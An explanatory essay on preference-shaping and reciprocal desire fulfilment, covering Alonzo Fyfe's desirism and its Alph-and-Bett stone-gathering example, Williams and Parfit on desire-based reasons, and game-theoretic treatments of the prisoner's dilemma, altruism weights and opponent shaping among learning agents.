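# Preference-shaping and reciprocal desire fulfilment: when agents have reason to change what others want

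## What does it mean to change what another agent wants?

Preference-shaping means changing what another agent wants, rather than what it believes, what it can do or what it stands to gain. An agent here is anything that acts on desires, such as a person, an animal or perhaps a machine. Parents shape preferences when they raise a child to hate cruelty, and much of the praise and blame between adults has the same aim. Preference-shaping is a topic in moral philosophy, where Alonzo Fyfe, who writes the blog *Atheist Ethicist*, has argued that even an agent who wants only to gather stones can have reason to change what others want. It is also a topic in game theory and in research on artificial learning agents, where one agent's conduct can alter what another learns to do. Sometimes two agents' desires come to fit together, so that each agent helps fulfil the other's desires by pursuing its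 own. This is called reciprocal desire fulfilment. But an agent may also have reason to shape another's desires in ways that serve only itself.

### Beliefs, desires and action

Philosophers commonly explain an action by pairing a desire for some end with a belief about how to achieve it. Nora wants a cup of tea and believes there is tea in the kitchen, so she goes to the kitchen. If she learns that there is none there, she still wants tea, so she goes to the shop instead. If she stops wanting tea, she stays in her chair even if there is plenty in the kitchen.

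According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that an organism desires *p* if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring *p* about. Here *p* is a proposition, something that can be true or false. In the entry's example of Nora, *p* could be "Nora drinks a cup of tea soon". This differs from "Nora owns a cup of tea someday", which could come true while she is still thirsty. The reference to belief excludes tics. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but she does not look for ways to stutter. Similarly, a desire can be defined as a state that moves an agent to make or keep some proposition true. A belief succeeds when it matches the world, whereas a desire succeeds when the world comes to match it.

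Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure, or to a thing's seeming good. They object that defining desire as a disposition to act is too broad, because a judgement of duty can also move a person to act. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in the merely behavioural sense of being disposed to pursue it from being genuinely attracted to it. The behavioural sense is enough to predict what agents will do to one another, but it may well not be enough to decide whether a change of desires has left somebody better off.

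A desire is fulfilled when the desired proposition is true, whether or not the agent feels satisfied. If tricksters persuade someone who wants to win an Olympic gold medal that she has won, she feels satisfied but her desire is unfulfilled. People disagree about whether fulfilment in this sense is the right measure of a good life, and about whether something a person never finds out can hurt her. The definition also affects how agents treat each other. A pleasant delusion could be enough for an agent that cared only about feeling satisfied, but an agent that wants the proposition to be true has to change the world, which includes other agents' desires.

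Most of the things people want in a day are means to something else, as when Nora wants the kettle on because she wants tea. In *Beliefs and Desires in Moral Claims* (2008), Fyfe pictures desires for ends as red marbles, beliefs as blue ones, and a desire for a means as a handful of both. Replacing one blue marble, a belief, changes the handful but leaves every red marble in it. A person can also want the same thing both as an end and as a means. For example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because worry would keep him awake.

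A malleable desire is one that outside influence can create, strengthen, weaken or remove. The desire for food is probably innate, but nobody is born wanting the Columbus Blue Jackets to win at hockey.

### Four ways to quiet a neighbour

Suppose a woman plays the trumpet at midnight and the man next door wants her to stop. He can tell her how thin the wall is. If she thought nobody could hear, and she minds keeping people awake, this will be enough. Fyfe's example of this kind of influence is a nurse who is about to give a patient the wrong type of blood. The patient only has to point out the mistake, because the nurse already wants to give the right blood. Information works through a desire the person already has, so learning about the wall will not stop a trumpeter who does not care who hears her.

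He can also change her options, for example by persuading the landlord to lock the practice room at ten. Or he can change her incentives by offering her twenty pounds for every quiet night or threatening to have her evicted. She would still like to play at midnight, but her desire for the money, or to keep the flat, now outweighs that.

He can also change her desires. By befriending her, perhaps, or thanking her warmly whenever she stops early, he may get her to care whether he sleeps or to stop liking late practice. This changes one of her ends, whereas the news, the lock and the money get her to be quiet without doing so. (In a loose sense the news about the wall also changes what she wants to do tonight, but only as a means to the same ends.) If he stops paying her, she starts playing again, but if she has come to care about his sleep, she keeps quiet even on a night when nobody could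 tell who was playing. Fyfe makes the same distinction about theft. The threat of punishment restrains a thief who expects the police to catch him, while an aversion to taking other people's things restrains him even when he is sure of getting away.

An incentive can gradually give someone a new desire. Suppose the man brings a cake after each quiet night. At first she keeps quiet to get the cake. After a year she may like quiet evenings even without it, and there need not be a particular day when this changed. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, proposes that reward-based learning can produce such desires. A small child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. Through this learning, the child tends to start wanting her presence for its own sake, whether or not it has noticed the connection.

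Fyfe relies on the same kind of process. In *Altering Desires as Ends* (2007), he grants that argument may get a person to eat liver and onions if eating them serves some other desire, but denies that it will get him to like them. A child who encounters spicy food amid praise for those who eat it is more likely to grow up liking it. One reader, writing as Atheist Observer, objected that conditioning works on rats, dogs and, to some degree, small children, but has at best a marginal effect on the ends of adults. Another replied that condemnation from a spouse or close friends differs from condemnation by a stranger. Neither offered experimental evidence. When a reader asked for psychological research, Fyfe answered that his claim was a logical one, that no set of beliefs entails a desire for an end. He may be right, but he also allows that reasoning might *cause* such a desire without entailing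 it, so we can't infer from the logical point how praise and argument compare in practice. Fyfe also mentions drugs and surgery as ways to change desires, though he notes that people tend to regard them as outside morality.

The border between belief and desire is also open to dispute. Michael Smith has proposed that a person who believes she would want something if she were rational tends to come to want it for its own sake. If so, the man might change the trumpeter's ends by reasoning with her after all. But it is hard to tell whether the new desire is a new end or just a way of fulfilling an old one, such as the desire to be rational. And if desiring something is simply believing it good, every change of desire is a change of belief. Anyone who sorts influence into four kinds must either reject that view or draw the border between beliefs about what is good and all other beliefs.

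A change in behaviour doesn't prove a change in desire either. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two bets of nearly equal expected value, then asked how much they would pay to play each. Many chose one bet but offered more money for the other. Nobody had tried to change what they wanted between the two questions, and asking in a different form was enough to change their answers. Similarly, the trumpeter may put her instrument away at ten only out of habit. It would be better evidence of a new desire if she began to look for other ways to let the man sleep, such as oiling the gate that squeaks under his window.

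### Whose desires change

The man could also work on himself and learn not to mind the noise. Harry Frankfurt called desires about one's own desires "second-order desires", and a wish that the trumpet did not bother him would be one. Having the wish is not enough to change him. Fyfe describes an addict who still craves the drug after somebody has fully convinced him that the craving is bad for him. At most, the argument can lead him to take steps that will weaken the craving. But a person who changes his own desires does so because of other desires of his own. If he changes his neighbour's desires, the desires that prompt the change are his rather than hers, and she may have had no say.

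In reciprocal shaping, two agents each change the other's desires. Over some months, the woman comes to care about the man's sleep, and he learns from her to like brass music before dinner. If she now wants a listener and he wants to hear a trumpet at six, their desires are complementary, meaning that they differ and acting on each helps to fulfil the other. Reciprocal shaping can also produce conflicting desires, as when two drivers teach each other to covet the same parking space.

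### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that represents how well a player does in an outcome. A choice is dominant if it gives the player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other player does. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

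The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. It fits the neighbours just as well if the man takes up the drums. Each of them can then keep quiet at night, which is to cooperate, or play, which is to defect. With the payoffs in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, hers first, the game looks like this:

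| | He keeps quiet | He plays |
|---|---|---|
| **She keeps quiet** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **She plays** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If he keeps quiet, she gets 5 by playing and 3 by keeping quiet. If he plays, she gets 1 by playing and 0 by keeping quiet. Playing is therefore dominant for her, and by the same reasoning for him, so in the only equilibrium both play and get 1 each. Both would have preferred the outcome in which they both keep quiet and get 3 each.

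The conventional names for the four payoffs are temptation (T = 5), reward (R = 3), punishment (P = 1) and sucker's payoff (S = 0). The argument from dominance depends only on their order, T > R > P > S. When the same two players meet repeatedly, the sizes matter too. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) gives the usual further condition as 2R > T + S. Here 6 > 5, so two players who take turns exploiting each other each earn less over two rounds than two who cooperate throughout.

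Repetition also lets each player answer a defection with a defection, which can make cooperation in each player's interest. Robert Axelrod explored this by running computer tournaments between strategies that other people had submitted. In the second, he entered 63 strategies and hid the length of the matches so that none could exploit a known last round. Repetition changes the players' incentives without requiring either to care more about the other.

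The numbers in the table are material payoffs, which are what each player gets from an outcome, counted before any change in preferences. If the woman came to care about the man's sleep, she would still get a material payoff of 0 for keeping quiet while he drummed, but she might no longer rank the outcomes by material payoff alone.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives payoffs for a stag hunt in which two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets −1.2, and one who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, so doubt about each other, rather than any temptation to exploit, keeps the hunters from the better one.

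### Reward, policy and learning update

Artificial agents often learn to play such games by trial and error. After each action, the training program returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy sets the probability of each action in each situation. A learning update adjusts the policy slightly, usually to make actions that have brought more reward more probable.

The smallest possible policy for the prisoner's dilemma is a single number *p*, the probability of cooperating. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, the learner's expected reward per round is

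3*pq* + 0·*p*(1 − *q*) + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + 1·(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*.

The expected reward changes with *p* at the rate −(1 + *q*), which is negative for every *q*. If both players start at one half, the expected reward is 2.25 and the rate is −1.5, so an update with a step size of 0.1 moves *p* from 0.5 to 0.35. Further updates take it to zero. Two such learners, each treating the other as fixed, both end up defecting and receive a reward of 1 each. The learner's update also depends on the other player's *q*. In this game *q* affects only how fast *p* falls, but in richer games this dependence allows opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its behaviour for its effect on how another learns.

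The learner's rewards stayed at 5, 3, 1 and 0 as it went from 0.5 to zero, so anyone who equates desire with reward must say that its desires did not change. But its policy, which is what moves it to act, changed completely. Writers on artificial agents often ignore this difference between reward and policy. Dafoe and colleagues list payoffs, goals, desires, utility function and reward function as alternative names for an agent's preferences. That does little harm in their own field, which "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given", but it would make it impossible to ask clearly whether one agent has changed another's desires.

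A reward signal comes from the training program, while a desire is a state of the agent. When training stops, the rewards stop too, but the policy can still produce actions. Those actions may also tend to bring about something other than what was rewarded, much as a child whose learning began with a full stomach ends up wanting its mother. Schroeder comes closest to equating reward and desire, since he holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Critics find it hard to accept the implication that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires. Yet even on Schroeder's theory, the child desires its mother's presence, not the brain signal through which it learned that desire.

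## Why would a self-interested agent have reason to change another's desires?

An agent that cares about nobody else still depends on other agents, because their actions affect whether it gets what it wants, and those actions depend partly on their own desires. Alonzo Fyfe's argument starts from this dependence. He has developed his theory mainly on his blog, and calls it desirism, though he used to call it desire utilitarianism. He does not treat a fulfilled desire as good in itself, and his argument works for an agent with no interest in whether anyone else gets what they want. The older name can give the wrong idea. One reader of his essay collection *A Better Place*, writing in *Desire Utilitarianism Versus Secular Benevolism* (2023), took the theory to be essentially about gratifying everyone's strongest motivations.

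Joel Marks uses the word "desirism" differently. In *Hard Atheism and the Ethics of Desire*, he applies it to living by one's rational desires instead of by morality, which he regards as a myth. He has since doubted the name, and in *Desirism* he concedes that his advice amounts to "Be rational" and need not mention desire. Fyfe, unlike Marks, believes that there are moral facts and that they concern which desires people have reason to promote in one another.

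### The argument step by step

In *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts* (2012), Fyfe imagines a man called Albert who wants to be married to Kate. If giving somebody else a certain desire would help to bring the marriage about, Albert has a reason to give them that desire. With its assumptions written out, the argument is:

1. A desires that P.
2. If B had a desire that Q, this would help to make or keep P true.
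3. A can give B the desire that Q.
4. An agent has a reason to do whatever would serve one of its desires.
5. Therefore, A has a reason to give B the desire that Q.

Fyfe describes this as "nothing more than means-ends rationality". Someone who needs $25,000 to buy a car they want has a reason to get the money, and another agent's desire can be a means just as money can.

P can be any proposition. Albert's desire is about himself, but a woman who wants strangers to have clean water has the same kind of reason to make her neighbours want this too. The causal claim that B's desire would help is false if B would not know how to act on the desire, or would always want to do something else more. The assumption that A can give B the desire is false if the desire isn't malleable or A has no means of influencing it.

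The link between desires and reasons comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Its shortest form is that A has a reason to φ (where φ stands for any action) if and only if A has some desire whose satisfaction φ-ing will serve. Fyfe uses this formula as it stands, but Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, offers it only as a starting point and calls it "certainly too simple". One of his worries is about false beliefs. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, even though he thinks he has one and drinking it would be rational given what he believes.

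Williams also holds that an agent's motives include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires, and that deliberation can add to them or remove some. A father may want his daughter to love the piano as he does, but lose that wish once he vividly imagines her practising for four hours a day. On Williams's account, he may never have had a reason to make her love the piano, even if he thought he did. Fyfe's argument can accommodate both corrections if the only desires that count are those the agent would keep after learning the facts and thinking them through.

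A reason of this kind belongs only to the agent whose motives it serves. Williams uses the example of Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation could lead him from his present motives to enlisting, Williams thinks he has no reason to enlist, whatever his family tells him. But the family wants a soldier, so by Fyfe's argument they have a reason to change what Owen wants, even if he has none to enlist. Williams mentions that moving rhetoric might change his desires.

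### Alph and Bett

Fyfe's simplest example, in the series of posts *Desirism Book* (2016), begins with one person, Alph, whose only desire is that the proposition "I am gathering stones" be true. Once Alph has gathered every stone, the proposition becomes false, so he has to scatter the stones before he can gather again. This chore is only a means to gathering, and there are so few stones that it takes up half his time.

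In June 2016, Fyfe added Bett, who has no desires. Alph has two syringes of serum. The red serum would give Bett a desire to gather stones, and the blue serum a desire to scatter them.

Suppose there are 100 stones, gathering or scattering a stone takes three minutes, and Alph works ten hours a day. On his own, he gathers for five hours and scatters for five. If he gives Bett the blue serum, Bett scatters the stones as fast as Alph gathers them, so Alph can gather for all ten hours.

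The effect of the red serum depends on who scatters the stones. If Alph and Bett share both jobs equally, they gather the 100 stones in two and a half hours and scatter them in another two and a half, so Alph still gathers for five hours a day. Fyfe writes that a second gatherer leaves Alph with half as many stones, which is true of each round, but the rounds also take half as long. Equal sharing is unlikely to last, though, because each would rather wait for the other to scatter. If Alph scatters all the stones while Bett waits, a round takes seven and a half hours, and Alph gathers for only two and a half of those hours.

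| Serum | Who scatters | Alph's gathering time in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | Alph | 5 hours |
| Blue | Bett | 10 hours |
| Red | Both equally | 5 hours |
| Red | Alph, while Bett waits | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Red | Neither, each waiting for the other | 0 hours |

Alph would do well out of the red serum only if he could gather the stones while Bett was scattering them, and Bett would have exactly the same reason to arrange things the other way round. So Alph has a reason to use the blue serum, as Fyfe concludes. (One sentence of the post has Alph gathering more if he gives Bett the *red* serum, but this is a slip, and the argument needs "blue".)

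If Alph gives Bett a copy of his own desire, he gains a rival, because the "I" in "I am gathering stones" refers to whoever has the desire. Alph's desire is fulfilled only if Alph gathers, and Bett's only if Bett does. Marks makes the same point about two people who want the last piece of cake. They seem to share a desire, but each can also be described as having a different one, to eat the cake personally. Earlier in *Desirism Book*, Fyfe distinguishes Alph's desire to gather from a desire that the stones be in one place, and this difference would change Alph's choice. If he only wanted the stones to be in one place, a copy of his desire would give him a helper who halved the work, and a Bett who loved scattering would be a nuisance.

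### Cooperation without sympathy

Alph does not care about Bett's welfare, or about fairness or cooperation, and he doesn't give Bett any such concerns either. Bett scatters because he wants to. Neither is tempted to stop doing what helps the other, so they don't need the threats and promises that might keep two players cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Williams had already come close to this conclusion. At the end of his essay, he asks whether it is rational for society to bring people up with motives such as a sense of fairness. He answers that we certainly have reason to encourage such dispositions, for example because we have them ourselves. But Alph has a reason to give Bett a desire that he himself lacks and would be worse off having.

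Fyfe infers that discovering altruism or empathy in human beings does not amount to discovering the foundation of morality. He also says that Alph and Bett don't have a moral system yet and that the injection is more like medicine, and he brings in praise and condemnation only later. The imaginary example shows that two agents can end up dividing their labour without any sympathy between them, but it can't settle whether human morality grew out of sympathy, which is a question about human history.

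### What the example leaves out

Unlike real agents, Bett starts with no desires, so he has nothing to lose and no reason to resist. If he had wanted to build a wall with the stones, he would have had a reason to avoid the syringe, and Alph might have had to spend time catching him. If the old desire had survived the injection, Bett might also have scattered the stones for only part of the day.

The serum is also free. If Alph had to work for a hundred hours to make it, he would miss fifty hours of gathering, which would take him ten days to make up at five extra hours a day. He would then have no reason to make it if he expected Bett to leave within a week. His reason also depends on whether something else could do Bett's job. Fyfe mentions that Alph might scatter the whole pile at once with explosives. If he had enough of them, he would gain almost nothing from changing Bett's desires.

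Agents with more than one desire have other reasons to weigh against this one. Fyfe allows that a person with a reason to get $25,000 may want other things more, such as time with friends. Williams likewise says that a person can have a reason to do something without having most reason to do it. A man who wants his neighbour to stop playing the trumpet at night may care even more about leaving her tastes alone. It is hard to say how he should compare the two desires. Williams thinks that deliberation includes considering which desire one gives most weight to, but denies that this requires a common unit. In *while were on the subject of metaethics*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one reader of Fyfe's e-book complained that they had found no calculus in it for weighing desires.

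Alph also knows what each syringe will do. Suppose instead that the labels have worn off and he has only one syringe, which is blue with probability *q*. If the red serum would leave him with all the scattering, he can expect 10*q* + 3⅓(1 − *q*) hours of gathering a day by using the syringe, compared with 5 hours if he leaves Bett alone. So if he wants as much expected gathering time as possible, he should use the syringe whenever *q* is above one quarter, even if it is probably red.

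But if the syringe is red and Alph is certain that it is blue, Williams would say that he has no reason to use it, just as the man has no reason to drink petrol. Derek Parfit, one of Williams's main opponents, agrees on this point. In *Rationality and Reasons*, he describes someone who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to. Mistakes like this are easy to make when changing people's desires. A sales manager might praise her staff for outselling each other, hoping that they will sell more, and find that they start stealing each other's clients. She was then wrong to think she had a reason to make them competitive.

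Alph must also care now about gathering later. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, discusses Parfit's example of a smoker who doesn't care about her further future, and still wouldn't after informed deliberation. If only present desires give reasons, she has no reason to stop smoking, even though she will badly want to be healthy once she has cancer. Similarly, if Alph cared only about gathering now, he would have no reason to put down a stone and pick up a syringe. This restriction matters more outside Alph's example, because changing a desire often takes months or years. The agents with most reason to try are those who already care about the distant future.

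None of the five steps concerns how the new desire affects B. Fyfe points out that Alph is not sacrificing Bett's interests, since he gives Bett ends that complement his own, but that is only because Bett had no interests to begin with. Alph would have just as much reason to use a serum that made Bett miserable, as long as Bett scattered just as fast.

### Do desires give reasons at all?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a desire gives an agent a reason. Parfit denies this. He holds that reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, never from the desires themselves. T. M. Scanlon, whom Heathwood quotes, says that having a desire for something "hardly ever" provides a reason to promote it, though he allows some trivial exceptions.

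A *motivating* reason explains an action, while a *normative* reason justifies it. If an exasperated parent hits a child for spilling her milk, the spilt milk explains the blow but doesn't justify it, so it is a motivating reason and not a normative one. Parfit and Scanlon are talking about normative reasons. In his 2012 post, Fyfe writes that Albert has a "motivating reason", but he also claims in the comments that desires are the only reasons for action that exist. One reader, Eli Horowitz, objected that motivating reasons only describe how people work. In basketball, he said, jumping at every fake is bad play, even for a player who wants to block the shot. Fyfe replied that this is bad play only because people want to win.

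Heathwood sets out four arguments that support Fyfe's side. Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acted, which it could not do if it had no connection to their motives. Christine Korsgaard similarly argues that a reason must be able to move the person who has it. The third argument is that it is hard to say what "A has a reason to φ" could mean, other than that A would want to φ after deliberating well. The fourth tries to fit reasons into the natural world. A reason seems to pull a person towards an action, and so does a desire, so we can perhaps identify one pull with the other. If reasons came from facts unrelated to anyone's desires, there would be no such pull to identify them with. This argument is closest to Fyfe's view, since he holds that reasons that don't come from desires aren't real.

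Heathwood considers the argument from arbitrariness perhaps the strongest on the other side. Alph injects Bett so that Bett will scatter stones, and he wants Bett to scatter them so that he can go on gathering. But he has no further reason for wanting to gather. If there is no reason to have that desire, it is hard to see how it can give him a reason to do anything else. Parfit says that theories of this kind are "built on sand".

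Fyfe says that readers who think Alph is wasting his life are consulting their own desires, and have found only that *they* would not want to live that way. This is fair, but the arbitrariness argument applies to every desire that does not rest on another, so it does not depend on a distaste for gathering stones. Fyfe also answers that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that a thirsty person needs no further reason to want the thirst to end. But thirst is unpleasant, so Parfit could say that the reason comes from the unpleasantness rather than the desire.

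Suppose Heathwood orders chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla. The natural justification is that he wanted chocolate, so his desire seems to give him a reason. Someone on Parfit's side can answer that the reason is the enjoyment he will get. But Heathwood thinks that to enjoy an experience *is* to have it while wanting to be having it, so the reason still seems to depend on a desire.

He gives two replies. First, this desire lies in the future, when he is eating the ice cream, whereas the arguments for desire-based reasons apply only to present desires. Second, the desire is only part of the enjoyment, and the enjoyment as a whole provides the reason. He compares this with knowledge. If knowledge is worth having, we have a reason to acquire it, and nobody can know something false. But it doesn't follow that we have a reason to make just any proposition true. Similarly, a reason can depend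 on a desire that doesn't provide it. Heathwood is inclined to accept that desires themselves never provide reasons.

If Alph enjoys gathering stones, then even on this view he has a reason to use the blue serum, because it would give him five more hours of enjoyment a day. But Fyfe doesn't say that Alph enjoys it. If Alph is driven to gather but takes no pleasure in it, Parfit could reasonably deny that he has any reason to gather or to inject Bett.

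The philosopher Ruth Chang defends a hybrid view, on which some reasons come from desires and others from what is valuable. Fyfe's conclusion still holds on that view, since he concludes only that A has *a* reason to change B's desires. But A might also have reasons that do not depend on what A wants, perhaps including reasons to leave B's desires alone. We could then no longer work out what A has most reason to do from A's desires alone.

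If desires never give reasons, the argument has to start from the claim that P is worth achieving. The step from ends to means still holds. For example, if it would be good for a drowning child to live, and a bystander would save her if he cared about her, then there is a reason to make him care. But wanting P is no longer enough to give someone a reason to change another's desires. On Fyfe's account, a swindler who wants his neighbours to be more trusting so that he can cheat them has a reason to make them so, whereas on Parfit's, merely wanting to cheat them does not give him one.

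Parfit also thinks that the most important practical reasons are reasons for having desires, and that desire-based theories cannot recognise them. Fyfe can recognise reasons of a sort here, since Alph has a reason to get Bett to want to scatter stones. But this is a reason for Alph, and it comes from the useful effects of Bett's desire, so it doesn't show that scattering stones is worth wanting. Heathwood makes a similar distinction about the smell of petrol. If desiring the smell will make one ill, the desire may be irrational, but that doesn't show that the smell itself is unworthy of desire.

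This dispute makes little difference to what agents will do. Alph is disposed to do whatever he believes will keep him gathering. If he believes the blue serum will do that, and nothing stops him, he will inject Bett whether or not anything justifies it.

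## When does shaping serve both agents, and when only one?

Giving someone a new desire can leave them better off, even if whoever does it acts only out of self-interest, but it can also leave them worse off. The result depends on how the new desire fits with other people's desires and on who else can shape desires.

### Identical, complementary and altruistic desires

Alph and a second stone-gatherer would have identical desires and become rivals, whereas Alph and a scatterer have complementary desires. But people who want the same thing aren't always rivals. If two neighbours both want the lamp outside their building to work, a call to the council from either of them may fulfil both desires, because the lamp works for both of them or for neither. Gathering stones is different, because one person can be doing it while the other isn't.

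*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a way to give artificial agents a shared goal. Each of *n* agents keeps 1/*n* of its reward and passes 1/*n* to each of the others, so they all receive the same amount. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player would get half the total, which is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Agents with a shared goal can still conflict if they have other desires. For example, if both neighbours hate waiting on the phone, each has a reason to leave the call to the other.

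An altruistic desire is a desire that another agent's desires be fulfilled. Fyfe (2012), in *Caring About "Desires that Tend to Fulfill Other Desires"*, distinguishes this from a desire that is merely useful to someone else. Suppose Sam wants a car delivered to San Francisco and Julie wants to drive there. Her desire is useful to him even if she doesn't care about him. But if Sam changes his mind and wants the car in Denver, her desire no longer helps him. If she wanted Sam's desires to be fulfilled, she would drive to Denver instead. Altruism is useful in a wider range of circumstances, as long as the altruist knows what the other person wants. But it can't be everyone's only desire. If Sam and Julie each wanted only that the other's desires be fulfilled, neither would have any reason to drive anywhere.

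Since altruists have other desires, the strength of their altruism matters. One of Fyfe's readers described John, who has inherited land and wants to farm it to support his family. His friend Jane wants him to give up the land to protect a rare beetle that lives in a pond there. John would like Jane to get what she wants, but the pond takes up more than half of his land, and he wants the farm more.

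### How much altruism is enough?

Economists often represent altruism by a single number, the altruism weight α. An agent ranks outcomes by its own material payoff plus α times the other agent's material payoff. If α is 0, the agent doesn't care about the other's payoff, and if α is 1, it cares about both payoffs equally. The agent will give up *x* so that the other can gain *y* if α is greater than *x*/*y*.

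For the neighbours with the trumpet and the drums, keeping quiet at night is cooperating and playing is defecting. If the man keeps quiet, the woman lowers her payoff from 5 to 3 by keeping quiet too, and raises his from 0 to 3. She gives up 2 so that he can gain 3, so she will keep quiet if her altruism weight α is above 2/3. If he plays, she lowers her payoff from 1 to 0 by keeping quiet and raises his from 1 to 5, so she will do this if α is above 1/4. When α is above 2/3, she prefers to keep quiet whatever he does, so cooperation is dominant. When α is below 1/4, defection is dominant.

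If her weight is between 1/4 and 2/3, she prefers to keep quiet when he plays and to play when he keeps quiet, so her choice depends on what she expects him to do. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, gives a formula for the weight she needs. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability *q*, she will cooperate when

α ≥ [(P − S) + *q*K] / [(T − P) − *q*K], where K = (T − R) − (P − S).

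With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, K is 1 and the condition becomes α ≥ (1 + *q*)/(4 − *q*). If she thinks he is equally likely to play or keep quiet, she needs a weight of about 0.43. She needs more altruism the more she trusts him to keep quiet, because playing gains her more when he is quiet.

In some other prisoner's dilemmas, trust has the opposite effect. Hashidate gives an example with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, in which an agent does especially badly by cooperating with a defector. To cooperate, an agent needs a weight of only 1/3 if it is sure the other will cooperate, but a weight of 1 if it is sure the other will defect. If people's weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria, so the same people could end up in either one, depending on what they expect of each other.

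Other researchers measure the same thing on different scales. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple of everyone's total payoff to each player's own payoff, and look for the smallest multiple that makes the outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. For the neighbours, that multiple is 2. The total already includes the player's own payoff, so each player counts their own payoff three times and the other's twice, which is the same as an altruism weight of 2/3. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calculates the largest share of their own reward that each player can keep while cooperation is dominant. Here each neighbour could keep 60% and pass on 40%, and 40/60 is again 2/3. The scales agree only if altruists care about the other's payoff in proportion to its size. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov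 games* (2026) uses logarithms of payoffs, so that doubling a small payoff counts for as much as doubling a large one, and this gives a different threshold.

Apt and Schäfer quote Robert Axelrod's advice to "teach people to care about the welfare of others", but show that this doesn't help in every game. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they don't. Their winnings always add up to zero, so caring about the total makes no difference. Altruism can lead two agents to an outcome that is better for both only if such an outcome exists.

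### A game in which each agent can shape the other

The following game is an illustration rather than a published model. Suppose neither neighbour has any altruism to begin with. Before they play the prisoner's dilemma, each decides whether to give the other an altruism weight of 0.8, perhaps through months of kindness. They decide at the same time, and for now shaping is free and always works. A neighbour with a weight of 0.8 will keep quiet whatever the other does, since 0.8 is above 2/3, and a neighbour with no altruism will play. The material payoffs, hers first, are:

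| | He shapes her | He leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|
| **She shapes him** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **She leaves him alone** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

If he shapes her, she gets 3 by shaping him and 0 by leaving him alone. If he leaves her alone, she gets 5 by shaping him and 1 otherwise. Shaping is therefore dominant for her, and by the same reasoning for him, so both shape even though neither cares about the other yet. Each then gives the other a weight of 0.8, both keep quiet, and they get 3 each instead of 1 each.

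The prisoner's dilemma arises because each player controls only their own action, and cooperating lowers their own payoff by 1 or 2. The other player's cooperation raises it by 3 or 4. By shaping, each neighbour in effect chooses the other's action instead of their own.

This also explains why neither neighbour has a reason to become altruistic alone. Suppose the woman could give herself a weight of 0.8 without affecting the man. She would then keep quiet whatever he did, so making herself altruistic is dominated, just as cooperating was in the original game. Becoming altruistic might be worthwhile if he treated altruists differently. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas (2025)* describes how altruism can evolve in a population whose members withhold cooperation from the selfish. She might also do better with a preference that depended on his.

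Kindness takes time and effort, so suppose that shaping reduces the shaper's payoff by *c*. Before subtracting *c*, she gains at least 3 by shaping him, so shaping is still dominant as long as *c* is below 3. But it can leave both of them worse off. If *c* is 2.5, both still shape each other, and each ends up with 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 each would have had if neither had shaped the other. For any *c* between 2 and 3, the shaping game is itself a prisoner's dilemma, and the neighbours would do better to agree not to shape each other. If *c* is between 3 and 4, shaping is worthwhile only for someone whose neighbour isn't doing it, and above 4 it is never worthwhile.

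### Who moves first

Suppose now that the woman shapes the man first, and he then decides whether to shape her. He still prefers to shape her, even though he now cares about her. If he leaves her alone, she plays while he keeps quiet, and he values this outcome at 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. If he shapes her, they both keep quiet, and he values this at 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4. Shaping her gains him 3 and loses her 2, but he counts her loss as only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

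The order matters more when shaping greatly reduces the shaper's own payoff. He now gains only 1.4 by shaping her, so he will do it only if the reduction is smaller than that. Suppose the reduction is 2. If they decide at the same time, they both shape, and each ends up with 1. If she goes first, she shapes him and he doesn't shape her back, so she ends up with 5 − 2 = 3 and he gets 0. He would have the same advantage if he went first, so each has a reason to go first.

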